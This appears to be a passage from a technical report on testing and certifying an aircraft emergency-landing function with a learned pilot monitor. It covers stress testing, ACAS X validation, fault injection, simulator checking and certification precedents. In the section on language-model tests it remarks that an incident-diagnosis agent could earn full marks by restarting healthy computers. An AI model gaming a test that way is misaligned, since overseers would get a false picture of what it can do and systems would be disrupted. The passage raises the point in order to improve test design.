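Suppose that 50 of 10,000 runs end in a crash, all of them after a signal failure. The estimated crash rate is

50 × (1/1,000) / 10,000 = 5 in a million

A crash probability of five in a million makes sense because the signal has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and the aircraft crashed in 5% of the roughly 1,000 runs in which it failed. Ordinary random simulation would need about ten million runs to produce 50 crashes.

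With 50 crashes, the margin of error is about 28%, so the rate is probably between 3.6 and 6.4 in a million. But this range is valid only if the weight is right. If the signal actually fails in one landing in 1,000, the crash rate is 50 in a million, and the simulator results won't reveal the mistake. The developer has to get the real probability from other data, such as records of signal interference. Where possible, the data should come from emergencies, because an electrical fault that forces an automatic landing may also disable the receiver.

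The 9,000 or so runs with a working signal can be misleading too. Each has a weight of about 1.1, so a single crash among them would add about 111 in a million to the estimate, 22 times its current total. Even if none of those runs crashed, by the rule of three their crash rate could be as high as 333 in a million. The estimate of five in a million therefore covers only crashes that follow a signal failure, and reporting it as the total crash rate would be a serious error.

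A condition missing from the simulator can make the estimate even less accurate. If the simulator omits ice on the runway, which occurs in one landing in 5,000 and causes a fatal overrun in a tenth of those, it misses 20 fatal accidents per million landings, four times the original estimate. Extra runs will not reveal them, however many there are.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best when developers already know which conditions to make more common. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for dangerous sequences of events that developers may not have thought of (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*).

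1. Developers build a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings. They give each possible disturbance, such as a gust or another aircraft's turn, a probability.
2. They define the failure they are looking for and a measure of how close each run came to it.
3. A search program chooses the disturbances step by step. Likely disturbances score better than unlikely ones. At the end of the run, the program gets a bonus for a failure, or a penalty that depends on how far the run was from one.
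4. The program repeats this thousands of times. It returns most often to choices that have scored well but keeps trying new ones.
5. It reports the most probable failure it has found, which developers can replay.

The score for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would cause a crash, and so would three moderate gusts with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The single gust scores −6.9 and the three gusts score −9.0 in total, so the program ranks the single gust higher.

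The search doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, which is useful when the developer won't give the assessor the source code. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that, for a complicated simulator, the search program can choose the starting numbers for the random-number generators instead of controlling each disturbance directly.

But finding the most probable failure doesn't show how often failures happen. In the example, three moderate gusts in one particular sequence have a probability of 1 in 8,000. If 100 such sequences each cause a crash, their combined probability is 1 in 80, more than 12 times that of the single gust. The search would still return the single gust as the most probable failure. Developers should use the search to find weaknesses and importance sampling to estimate how often those weaknesses cause failures.

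### The ACAS X collision-avoidance systems

Engineers have used most of these methods on ACAS X, a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners. Both track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot how to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The pilot normally carries out the instruction, so the system doesn't usually intervene itself. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* examines a version in which the autopilot responds, because pilots' responses often differ from those TCAS is designed for. ACAS X is conventional automation, although engineers compute its advice in advance and store it in large tables.

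Mid-air collisions are so rare that testers instead count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These are also rare, so testers use an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. They fit it to radar recordings and use it to generate new encounters, many of them closer than the recorded ones.

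EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the European tests of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The tests used a model based on about 12 million flight hours of radar data from six air traffic organisations. Where the recordings showed that the older system, TCAS, had given an order, the analysts removed the order's effect from the flight path. Otherwise they would have tested ACAS Xa on encounters that TCAS had already made safer.

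The simulated encounters represent about 30 billion flight hours. This is feasible because the simulator skips the hours in which nothing happens and runs only the encounters, which last about 70 seconds each. The total exceeds the 3 billion hours needed to claim a rate below one in a billion hours, but the model that generated the encounters is based on only 12 million hours of recordings. By the rule of three, a kind of encounter that never appeared in the recordings could still happen as often as once in 4 million hours, or 7,500 times in 30 billion. The model can combine familiar turns and climbs in new ways, but it may leave out behaviour that was absent from the recordings.

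#### Risk ratio and alert rate

The main safety measure compares the same encounters with and without the system:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system / near-collisions without it

In 500,000 simulated encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found a risk ratio of 1.59% for the current version of TCAS when both aircraft followed its instructions. For every 10,000 near-collisions without TCAS, there would be 159 with it. TCAS fails to prevent some of these and causes the others by sending one aircraft into the other's path. EUROCONTROL reports the two groups separately, as unresolved and induced risk. The same distinction applies to deaths that the emergency-landing function fails to prevent and deaths that it causes.

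Lee and colleagues report results for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters. The first set comes from a model of US airspace.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | Near-collisions per 100,000 with TCAS | With ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |

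The two systems are the same in every row, but the benefit ranges from 17% to 54%. A developer could therefore make ACAS Xa look three times as beneficial by choosing a different set. EUROCONTROL considers European and US traffic different enough to need separate models. In its own simulations, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their orders and by about 47% when one pilot didn't.

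The second figure matters because pilots often don't comply fully, as the Boston radar data showed. Any risk ratio that assumes full compliance is therefore a best case.

ACAS Xa also gave about 60% fewer orders than TCAS in the European simulations. SESAR Joint Undertaking assumed that TCAS gives an order about once every 800 flight hours in Europe and that half of these orders are operationally undesired. That is 625 undesired orders per million hours, compared with the invented figure of 10 unneeded interventions for the emergency-landing function. An order to change height is much less drastic than an automatic landing, but EUROCONTROL warns that frequent false alerts may lead pilots to ignore many orders, including necessary ones.

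ACAS Xa gives fewer alerts than TCAS, but it also gave an order in fewer of the very close encounters, 85% compared with 97% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL says the missing orders were all in encounters where the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and its simulations showed no harm to safety. TCAS was also slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

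EUROCONTROL found these exceptions because it looked for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse. Other developers should do the same, since an average improvement can hide a group of flights that became less safe. Another MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) report, on TCAS, explains that a fix for one type of encounter often unexpectedly makes the system worse in others. It also describes a change to the part of TCAS that reverses an order, proposed after weaknesses were observed in Europe when one aircraft didn't follow its order. Simulation before service had therefore not been enough.

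#### Stress tests and flight tests

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the two aircraft passed through the same altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the system's instruction, so following it sent one aircraft towards the other.

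The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, all three aircraft received orders to follow the same climb rate, which did not separate them. This happened because the systems coordinate in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which is some reassurance that the search finds real weaknesses.

The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then selected the most harmful manoeuvres it could find, so the 18% isn't a collision rate. The other 82 encounters weren't necessarily safe, because Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

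The search could also vary only what the simulator allowed. It controlled how the pilots flew, except for how they responded to orders. The simulated sensors had no errors, and every pilot obeyed after a fixed delay. The search therefore could not find a near-collision caused by a wrong height reading or by a pilot who ignored an order, however long it ran.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues looked for cases in which one system failed and the other didn't. They found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, from ten starting situations, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting situations. The number of starting situations is the better count, because several near-collisions from one start may be small variations on the same event. An assessor could use the same kind of comparison on a retrained version of a learned system to see which situations it handles worse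 than the old version.

Flight tests check whether the real equipment behaves as it does in the simulator. Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes three flight-test events with a prototype of ACAS Xr, another member of the family, using two ground-based radars and one on the aircraft. All three radars gave the system useful information about other aircraft, and the tests recorded anomalies for engineers to investigate. Flight tests can't supply large numbers of encounters, so NASA simulated about 10 million with ACAS Xr, allowing for pilot delays of up to 19 seconds.

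Testing of ACAS Xa provides strong evidence about the logic that chooses its orders, but little about whether that logic will receive correct data. EUROCONTROL tested the logic on the equivalent of 30 billion flight hours, but the part that tracks other aircraft had only tens of thousands, often from flight trials. Even if 30,000 hours passed without a tracking fault, such a fault could still occur once in 10,000 hours. Two recent TCAS tracking bugs reached service despite careful testing, and engineers needed more than a year to detect and correct them.

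EUROCONTROL nevertheless recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service. According to a later EUROCONTROL guide, Europe's equipment rules cover only TCAS, ACAS Xa and a related version, and the other ACAS X versions had no approval in Europe when the guide was published.

#### Proving properties of neural-network versions

The tables in ACAS X are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the advice in much less memory. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that a network alone doesn't preserve the tables exactly. In rare situations, its advice may differ from what engineers tested.

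*Formal verification* tries to prove that something holds for every input in a given range, including those nobody has tested. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A tiny network of this kind might calculate

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2)

for any *x* between 0 and 5. To prove that *y* is never negative, an engineer can consider two cases. If *x* is at most 2, the second term is zero and *y* equals *x*. If *x* is greater than 2, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 2), which is 2. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a practical program has to rule out most of them without examining them one by one.

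In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used mathematical proof to check 45 prototype networks, each with 300 units, for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. For many of the networks, they proved that the advice would never be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead, within the ranges they specified. They also found inputs that violated other properties, which is equally useful because a developer can correct the violations before the system enters service.

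Such a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and it assumes correct inputs. It also applies to a single moment, whereas a near-collision can result from a series of orders that each look reasonable. Lee and colleagues explain that methods for proving safety over a whole encounter work poorly on large systems, so engineers often simplify the system or test only parts of it. Werner and colleagues describe a different approach, a hybrid design called the "Safety Net", which still reduces the memory needed but ensures that the compressed data stay correct.

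These methods are much less helpful for a learned monitor that watches the pilot through a camera. ACAS Xu takes a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so engineers can specify "straight ahead and approaching" exactly, but nobody can specify "unconscious" as a range of brightness values for a million pixels. An engineer could still prove that the monitor cannot start a landing by itself, because that rule is in the conventional software around it.

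### Faults, past incidents and real equipment

*Fault injection* means deliberately giving the system bad data or disabling part of it. It can measure how often the function lands safely when an emergency corrupts its inputs, a value that had to be invented (20%) for the earlier analysis. Since the developer chooses the faults, the result is a success rate for those faults. It estimates the rate in real emergencies only if the developer weights each fault by how often it occurs.

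The number of fault combinations grows quickly. Eight sensors with six kinds of fault each give 48 possible faults. Covering five phases of flight takes 240 tests with one fault, 5,640 with two and 86,480 with three. Developers can run all of these in a fast simulator, but they should start with combinations that one event could cause, such as faults in sensors that share a power supply.

The details of a fault can matter as much as its type. On Qantas Flight 72, the protection failed only when false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. A tester who injected one spike at a time would never have found the flaw. Suppose two spikes would expose it, but only if the gap between them was right to within a twentieth of a second. A tester who chose gaps at random from zero to a minute would succeed about once in 600 attempts. Adaptive stress testing could do better if nearly correct gaps moved the aircraft's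 nose slightly, because the search could use those movements to find the right gap. If nothing happened until the gap was within that tolerance, the method would lose most of its advantage.

Replaying past incidents tests the system on events that developers didn't have to imagine. EUROCONTROL's tests of ACAS Xa were guided by criteria from SESAR, a European air traffic research programme. These criteria include encounters like the one over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when two aircraft collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller's conflicting instruction. The collision killed 71 people. A developer should withhold some incidents from the engineers who design the system, because passing a test is much weaker evidence if they designed the system to pass it.

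A recording also can't respond to what the system does. If the function turns left where the real pilot flew straight on, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and the developer needs a simulator to continue. Replay is more useful for measuring how often the function would have been triggered. A developer could run the function on 300,000 hours of ordinary flight recordings and count how often it would have asked whether the pilot was responsive.

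If the system would have asked the pilot a question once every 100 hours, it would ask 10,000 in a million hours. To keep unneeded interventions below ten in that time, healthy pilots must leave fewer than one question in 1,000 unanswered. The recordings can't show whether pilots would answer, and finding that out requires surprise trials with people. If the system asked half as often, twice the share of questions could go unanswered, and the developer can test that change on the same recordings in an afternoon.

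In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the real flight computer runs while a simulator supplies its sensor signals and responds to its commands. This can reveal problems that a software simulation leaves out, such as a computer that becomes too slow when several alarms arrive together. The test has to run in real time, so 10,000 landings of 20 minutes each would take 139 days on one test rig. A sensible compromise is to run the failures found in simulation on the real equipment, along with a random sample of successful landings. If landings that succeeded in simulation fail on the rig, the developer has to correct the simulator and repeat the earlier simulations.

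### Scenarios and tests for language models

Language models can suggest conditions that developers forgot. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) present a system that does this on a laptop. One language model uses the requirements and a description of the surroundings to write test scenarios, mainly layouts of obstacles and goals for a robot. A second model criticises them, and a simulator runs the improved versions. The system then writes variations on scenarios that caused problems or tries something new.

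Hodge and colleagues report that their method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods did. Finding more failures helps a developer only if the failures are realistic and differ from each other. The researchers group similar failures to identify what triggers them, which also helps distinguish one kind of failure from another. Whether the failures are realistic depends largely on the model that criticises the scenarios, which may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote them. Engineers who know the domain should therefore check at least a sample of the failures.

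For the emergency-landing function, a language model might generate a scenario in which the pilot's dog climbs onto the seat and keeps nudging the controls, so the function never detects that the pilot is unconscious. This scenario is useful because a sensor expert could easily overlook the failure. But it comes without a probability, and a language model's guess would be a poor weight for importance sampling. The developer should fix the weakness if the fix is cheap and otherwise look for data on passengers and animals.

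Past incidents are also a natural source of tests for language models. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Junjielong Xu and colleagues collected 335 failures from three business computer systems and asked language models to find the causes in the records. The best model solved about 11%. Models have improved greatly since, so that result is out of date. A test of this kind can measure diagnosis after the event, but not whether an agent with the authority to act would have made the outage worse.

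Even a perfect score on 335 incidents would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on similar incidents was below 0.9%. The failure rate on new incidents could be higher if the tested ones were in the model's training data. An agent may also respond differently each time, so the developer should run each incident repeatedly. An agent that succeeds on an incident 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The developer should also include cases in which nothing is wrong, because otherwise an agent could get full marks even if it restarts healthy computers.

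### Checking the simulator against reality

Nearly all of these results depend on a simulator. Developers can't check its predicted crash rate if there have been no real crashes, but they can check its predictions for less serious events that happen more often. The table shows invented figures for errors in the function's height reading during 10,000 approaches.

| Height error | Approaches predicted by the simulator | Approaches recorded |
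|---|---|---|
| More than 50 feet | 500 | 490 |
| More than 100 feet | 50 | 98 |
| More than 150 feet | 5 | 20 |
| More than 200 feet | 0.5 | 4 |
| More than 250 feet, enough to cause a crash | 0.05 | 0 |

The simulator's prediction matches the record well in the first row, but the predicted number then falls by a factor of ten from one row to the next, while the recorded number falls by a factor of about five. A developer who checked only the first row would miss this. If the pattern continues, there will be about 0.8 crashes per 10,000 approaches, 16 times the prediction. The absence of crashes so far is consistent with both figures. Extending the pattern is a guess, because a different kind of fault could cause most of the largest errors, but the comparison is enough to reject the simulator's crash rate.

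Developers can also test parts of the simulator in conditions they can safely create. Some pilots train in low-pressure chambers, where they experience a lack of oxygen under medical supervision. With the pilots' consent, a developer could record how their control movements change before they stop responding, and compare these with the simulated pilot's movements. The developer should write down the simulator's prediction first, because it is easy to adjust a simulator to fit results that are already known. A chamber can't reproduce a stroke or a seizure, so those parts of the simulated pilot would need other evidence, such as hospital recordings.

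EUROCONTROL had experts judge whether its encounters were realistic, and analysts compared the encounters with radar data and an older European model. Egis Avia, a French company, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory also examined samples with their own simulators. These outside checks could reveal programming errors, but they are less likely to reveal a mistaken assumption that everyone shares. Shared assumptions are a concern because the European model is an adaptation of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's American one.

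The developer should vary any assumptions that remain uncertain and see whether the decision changes. For example, the emergency-landing function might remain worthwhile whether 10% or 50% of emergencies corrupt its inputs, but not if healthy pilots fail to cancel twice as often as assumed. The developer should then focus further work on trials with pilots, because a million more simulated landings would only give a more precise answer based on the same doubtful assumption.

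A simulator that was accurate when it was built can also become outdated. The European encounter models available in 2015 were more than ten years old by the time of the ACAS Xa tests. By then, airliners were flying higher and often more slowly, and the number of navigation points in one control centre's computer had grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison with new recordings, including those from shadow operation, even if the function itself has not changed.

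The first real emergency can be very informative even though it is only one event. Suppose a developer had built an Autoland simulator on the assumption that 99% of automatic activations would follow a pilot's incapacitation. If the operator's account of the King Air landing is correct, the first landing in a real emergency was among the other 1%. That could be chance, but the developer should first question the assumption that conscious pilots nearly always cancel the activation.

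## Where comparison with established safety assessment holds and where it fails

Developers who can't collect enough test evidence often argue by comparison instead. They may say that an emergency-landing function meets the failure limit for airliners, that it flies better than a person, or that similar equipment has worked for years. Such comparisons can save a lot of work, but only if the two cases are alike in the relevant ways. The assessor has to find out what made the argument sound in its original setting, and whether that is also true of a system that acts in emergencies.

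### One failure in a billion flight hours

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA explains, British regulators started from the rate of severe accidents at the time, about one in a million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

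one in a million × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion

The FAA has kept this figure because airliners designed with it have been acceptably safe in service. It applies the figure only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and doesn't treat it as a goal for the accident rate.

The limit depends heavily on the starting values. *AC 23.1309-1E*, the FAA's guidance for small aircraft, follows the same steps for light single-engine aircraft, but it starts from about one fatal accident in 10,000 hours of flying in poor visibility and assumes ten catastrophic failure conditions. The resulting limit for each condition is one occurrence in a million hours. For a heavier aircraft such as a King Air, the limit is one in 100 million.

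With the invented values used earlier, unneeded interventions cause 0.15 fatal accidents per million hours. This rate would be well within the limit for a light piston aircraft but 15 times the limit for a King Air, although the function is equally likely to kill a healthy pilot in either. A developer could truthfully say that the function meets the limit for light aircraft, but this mostly reflects how dangerous flying them already is.

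For airliners, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the US rule that took effect that September, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the accompanying circular, as a guideline, and meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The rule also exempts some hazards, such as jammed flight controls, from these limits because nobody can work out their probabilities. It exempts escape slides and emergency lighting for the same reason, since people may have to evacuate an aircraft in too many different circumstances to calculate. For this equipment, the FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

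This is a useful precedent for the emergency-landing function, because nobody can list every way a pilot and an aircraft might get into trouble. A regulator could require features such as a separate battery, and demonstrations on a fixed set of emergencies. But an escape slide is idle for most of its life, while the function constantly decides whether to act, so the regulator would still have to set a numerical limit on unneeded interventions.

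### Why hardware failure rates don't fit a learned system

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out. If 1,000 identical pumps run for 1,000 hours each and ten fail, an engineer can estimate one failure per 100,000 hours and expect roughly the same rate next year. The pumps fail at different times and for mostly unrelated reasons.

A learned system's errors are *systematic*. A model that no longer changes will usually give the same wrong answer to the same input in every aircraft. Under the FAA's definitions, it hasn't even failed, because a failure means that a part no longer works as intended, and a badly trained model never did. The randomness comes from the inputs, so the error rate depends on where and when people fly:

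error rate = sum, over all conditions, of (share of hours in that condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose low sun confuses the learned monitor, which then repeatedly triggers the function's question, leading to one unneeded intervention per 1,000 hours of low sun. If the sun is low for 1% of flying hours, that is ten unneeded interventions per million flying hours. An operator in the far north, with low sun for 20% of its flying hours, would have 200 per million with the same software. That is well above the rate of 55 per million at which the function does as much harm as good.

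A second camera running the same model would prevent almost none of the errors caused by low sun, and the monitors in other aircraft flying west that evening would probably be wrong too.

A measured error rate is still useful if the developer reports it separately for each condition, along with how common that condition will be in service. Under one FAA rule for hardware, a failure condition that can occur only in certain phases of flight has to meet the limit in those phases, and the developer may not average the risk over the whole flight. Applying this rule to the function would mean reporting missed interventions per emergency, so that long hours of quiet cruising don't lower the reported rate.

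### Equipment that waits for an emergency

Airliners carry some systems needed only when something else goes wrong, such as fire detectors and extinguishers in the cargo hold. The FAA normally treats the loss of such protection as a major failure condition, which it allows up to about once in 100,000 hours. This limit is much more lenient than the one for catastrophic failures because losing the protection is harmless unless there is also a fire. This precedent supports Garmin's argument that an automatic landing system for an incapacitated pilot can be less reliable than one for routine use.

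The difficulty is that such equipment can fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a *latent failure*. If a part fails at rate *r* and someone checks it every *T* hours, the chance that it is broken when an emergency begins is about

r × T / 2

At one failure per 100,000 hours and a check every 100 hours, the function would be broken in about one emergency in 2,000. With a check every 10,000 hours, it would be broken in about one in 20. The FAA suggests keeping *r* × *T* to at most 1/1,000 for latent failures that could contribute to the worst outcomes, which at this failure rate also means a check every 100 hours.

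These rules work well for the function's radio, battery and sensors. A regular check could also reveal that the camera is out of focus or that the model's file is damaged, but it can't find an error that the model learned in training. In the earlier example, the function missed 5% of emergencies with everything working, while latent hardware failures would make it miss only 0.05% with checks every 100 hours. A developer could therefore meet every hardware limit without addressing the cause of most missed emergencies.

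### Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged, because such accidents are too rare to count. The method became established after the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as losing power from the grid. For each event, they draw a tree of the safety systems that then have to work, and estimate how likely each is to fail. They multiply the probabilities along each branch and add up the results for the branches that end in core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark.

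Suppose a reactor loses grid power once in 25 years and has two standby diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor would lose all power once in 250,000 years. Analysts correct for common causes with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both generators:

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

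With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, both fail about six times in 10,000, and the reactor loses all power about once in 42,000 years. The common cause accounts for most of this risk, although it produces only one failure in 20.

This calculation rests on good data. Plants typically test their standby generators every month, a test start is much like a real one, and operators of many similar plants pool their records. Analysts can estimate both *p* and β from these records, but only for causes that have already produced failures. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami left only one of the plant's emergency diesel generators able to supply power.

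By then, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered major core damage, three of them at Fukushima, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The reactors were too different for this to be a fair test of the American benchmark, but it is a reason to distrust very small calculated frequencies.

The method transfers to parts of the emergency-landing function. Pilot incapacitation takes the place of losing grid power, and medical and accident records give a rough idea of its frequency. The radio and sensors have ordinary failure rates. But nobody can test the learned monitor every month by incapacitating a pilot, and nobody has records from which to estimate β for two learned models. If each model misses 5% of emergencies, both will miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but about 2.6% if β is 0.5.

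Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when computers replaced older protection equipment, and largely avoided relying on a failure probability for software. Under US policy from the 1990s, designers must consider a software error that disables every channel of a protection system at once, and show that the plant would stay safe, if necessary by using a different kind of backup. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave risk calculations a larger role. The British reactor Sizewell B has a second protection system that doesn't use software.

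Regulators are taking a similar approach to AI. In joint principles published in 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, the UK and the US asked developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how independently the system acts. An assessor of the emergency-landing function could follow the older software policy by assuming that the learned monitor is wrong and asking what else would detect an unconscious pilot. In the specification, the question posed after ten minutes without control inputs would do so, although slowly.

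### Safer than which human?

"Safer than a human" depends on who would be flying otherwise, which differs from case to case.

| Situation | Who would fly without the function | What the function has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The lone pilot is unconscious | Nobody, or a passenger | A very high chance of a fatal crash |
| The pilot is conscious but overloaded | A busy pilot | That pilot's performance in the same emergency |
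| The function misjudges a healthy pilot | A healthy pilot | The small risk of an ordinary flight |

A plane can still land safely after its pilot loses consciousness. In May 2022, a passenger with no flying experience landed a Cessna in Florida with an air traffic controller's help. But such cases are rare, so even a fairly unreliable automatic landing function would be a great improvement.

A healthy pilot is a much harder baseline to improve on than an unconscious one. Private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. In the earlier example, an unneeded intervention that the pilot fails to cancel is fatal one time in 20, the same risk as about 5,000 hours of ordinary private flying. A developer who compares the function only with an unconscious pilot leaves out the harm it could do when the pilot is healthy.

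An overall accident rate can also hide poor performance in emergencies. Suppose that in a million flight hours, including 20 emergencies, human pilots have eight accidents in routine flying and four in emergencies, while an automated pilot has two in routine flying and eight in emergencies. The automated pilot has fewer accidents overall (10 rather than 12) but twice as many in emergencies. A regulator deciding whether to use it only in emergencies would need to compare the emergency figures.

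Waymo's record shows the same gap between average performance and performance in emergencies. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, over 56.7 million miles. That is strong evidence about ordinary driving, even though it comes from the company. But the traffic lights were working for nearly all of those miles, so the figure did not indicate what would happen in the San Francisco power cut.

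People also tend to cope better than learned systems with unfamiliar inputs. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a study in which AI classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians in images similar to its training data, but its performance fell significantly on other images. Emergencies are likely to produce unfamiliar inputs, so developers have to compare people and machines on those inputs.

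#### Reference drivers

Regulators of automated cars have tried to define more precisely the human driver they use for comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers included in an average of all drivers. A *reference-driver model* goes further and describes the careful driver's behaviour in numbers.

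UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a human driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. If the gap is closing at 40 km/h, the cars come about 13 metres closer before the driver brakes and another 11 metres during braking. The model driver avoids a collision if the other car is more than about 24 metres ahead when the danger becomes apparent, and an automated car should too. This requirement depends on which human is modelled, since a driver who took one second longer to react would need about 35 metres, nearly 50% more.

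In 2022, Waymo researchers compared the company's software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. In simulations of a small set of fatal crashes in Arizona, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This model is a much more demanding standard than the average driver, but Waymo chose it and ran the test itself.

Reference drivers are useful when people agree on the right response and it is simple enough to model, as with braking for a car that cuts in. Neither condition holds when a pilot has smoke in the cabin, conflicting readings from two sensors and a choice of three airports. For the emergency-landing function, a developer could model a competent pilot who takes over during a false alarm close to the ground, since the right action there is usually clear. For most emergencies, trials with real pilots in the same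 simulated situation would be more convincing.

### Proven in use

Long experience with equipment is good evidence of how it will perform a task if it has often performed that task. Protective relays, for example, disconnect faulty power lines many times a year across a large grid. North American grid companies classify each operation as correct or incorrect, and about 7% have been incorrect in recent years. Engineers can study how relays behave in thousands of real faults.

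Such experience with the emergency-landing function would accumulate very slowly. If 1,000 aircraft fly 300 hours each in a year, and pilots become incapacitated once in a million hours, the chance of no emergency that year is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The fleet would need about 330 years to collect the 99 successful interventions that would support a success rate of 97%. Garmin's Autoland had been on the market for more than five years before its first landing in a real emergency, during which the pilots were apparently conscious.

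Flight hours without an emergency still show how often the function takes over from healthy pilots and how reliable its hardware is. A developer who reports "300,000 hours without an accident" has learned something about unneeded interventions but almost nothing about missed ones.

Established standards set strict conditions for using past experience to argue that a system is safe. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident before a developer can use such an argument at the most demanding safety level. Even then, the developer can have only 70% confidence that the incident rate is below one per billion hours, since −ln 0.3 is about 1.2. The hours count only if the part and its use stay the same, or if an analysis shows that the changes don't matter.

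The FAA accepts service experience as evidence for the most serious failure conditions if the installation is very simple and closely matches earlier ones in design and operating conditions. For complex systems, the developer must rigorously establish the similarity and show that the older system complied with the rules, which usually requires all of the older system's design data. A new company that compared its learned function with Garmin's Autoland would therefore need design data that Garmin is unlikely to share.

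Retraining makes these conditions even harder to meet. A developer may update a learned model several times a year, whereas a carmaker may use the same valve for ten years. After an update, the assessor could still accept earlier operating experience as evidence for the unchanged radio and battery, but the new model would need new evidence.

### Learning assurance and the declared domain

Because nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour back to written requirements, EASA has developed *learning assurance*, which traces the data and the training process instead. Werner and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, describe its purpose as giving enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. In simplified form, developers do the following:

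1. They declare the operational domain of the whole system, such as flights by day and night below 25,000 feet.
2. They derive a more detailed domain for the learned part, such as the range of light levels that reach the camera and how common each is. EASA calls this the *operational design domain*, a term that carmakers use for the whole vehicle.
3. They collect data and check that the data cover this domain in realistic proportions.
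4. They train the model and test it on data they have kept separate.
5. They install the model on the aircraft's computer, test it again and check the whole system against its requirements.

This gives the assessor something definite to examine. If the declared domain includes pilots in oxygen masks, the developer has to produce data on them. But EASA sets objectives without specifying how to meet them. Werner and colleagues proposed tables and procedures for some of this work and tried them on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks. The resulting domain was more detailed than earlier descriptions of the same use. However, their example has fairly simple inputs, and they acknowledge that their framework covers only some of EASA's objectives.

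Emergencies are a problem for any method based on a declared domain. If the developer leaves cabin smoke out of the domain, learning assurance provides no evidence about what the monitor does in a fire. If the developer includes smoke, the data have to represent real fires, which are rare and hard to stage.

Covering each condition separately isn't enough either. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of pilots, of which 2% show an oxygen mask, 1% show smoke and 5% were made at night. Each condition appears in at least 100 recordings. But if the conditions are independent in the data, the expected number of recordings with all three is

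10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1

A fire at night would produce all three at once. Every value would be inside the declared domain, but the model would probably never have encountered the combination. The assessor should therefore ask for data on the combinations an emergency would cause, even if they are very rare in ordinary flying.

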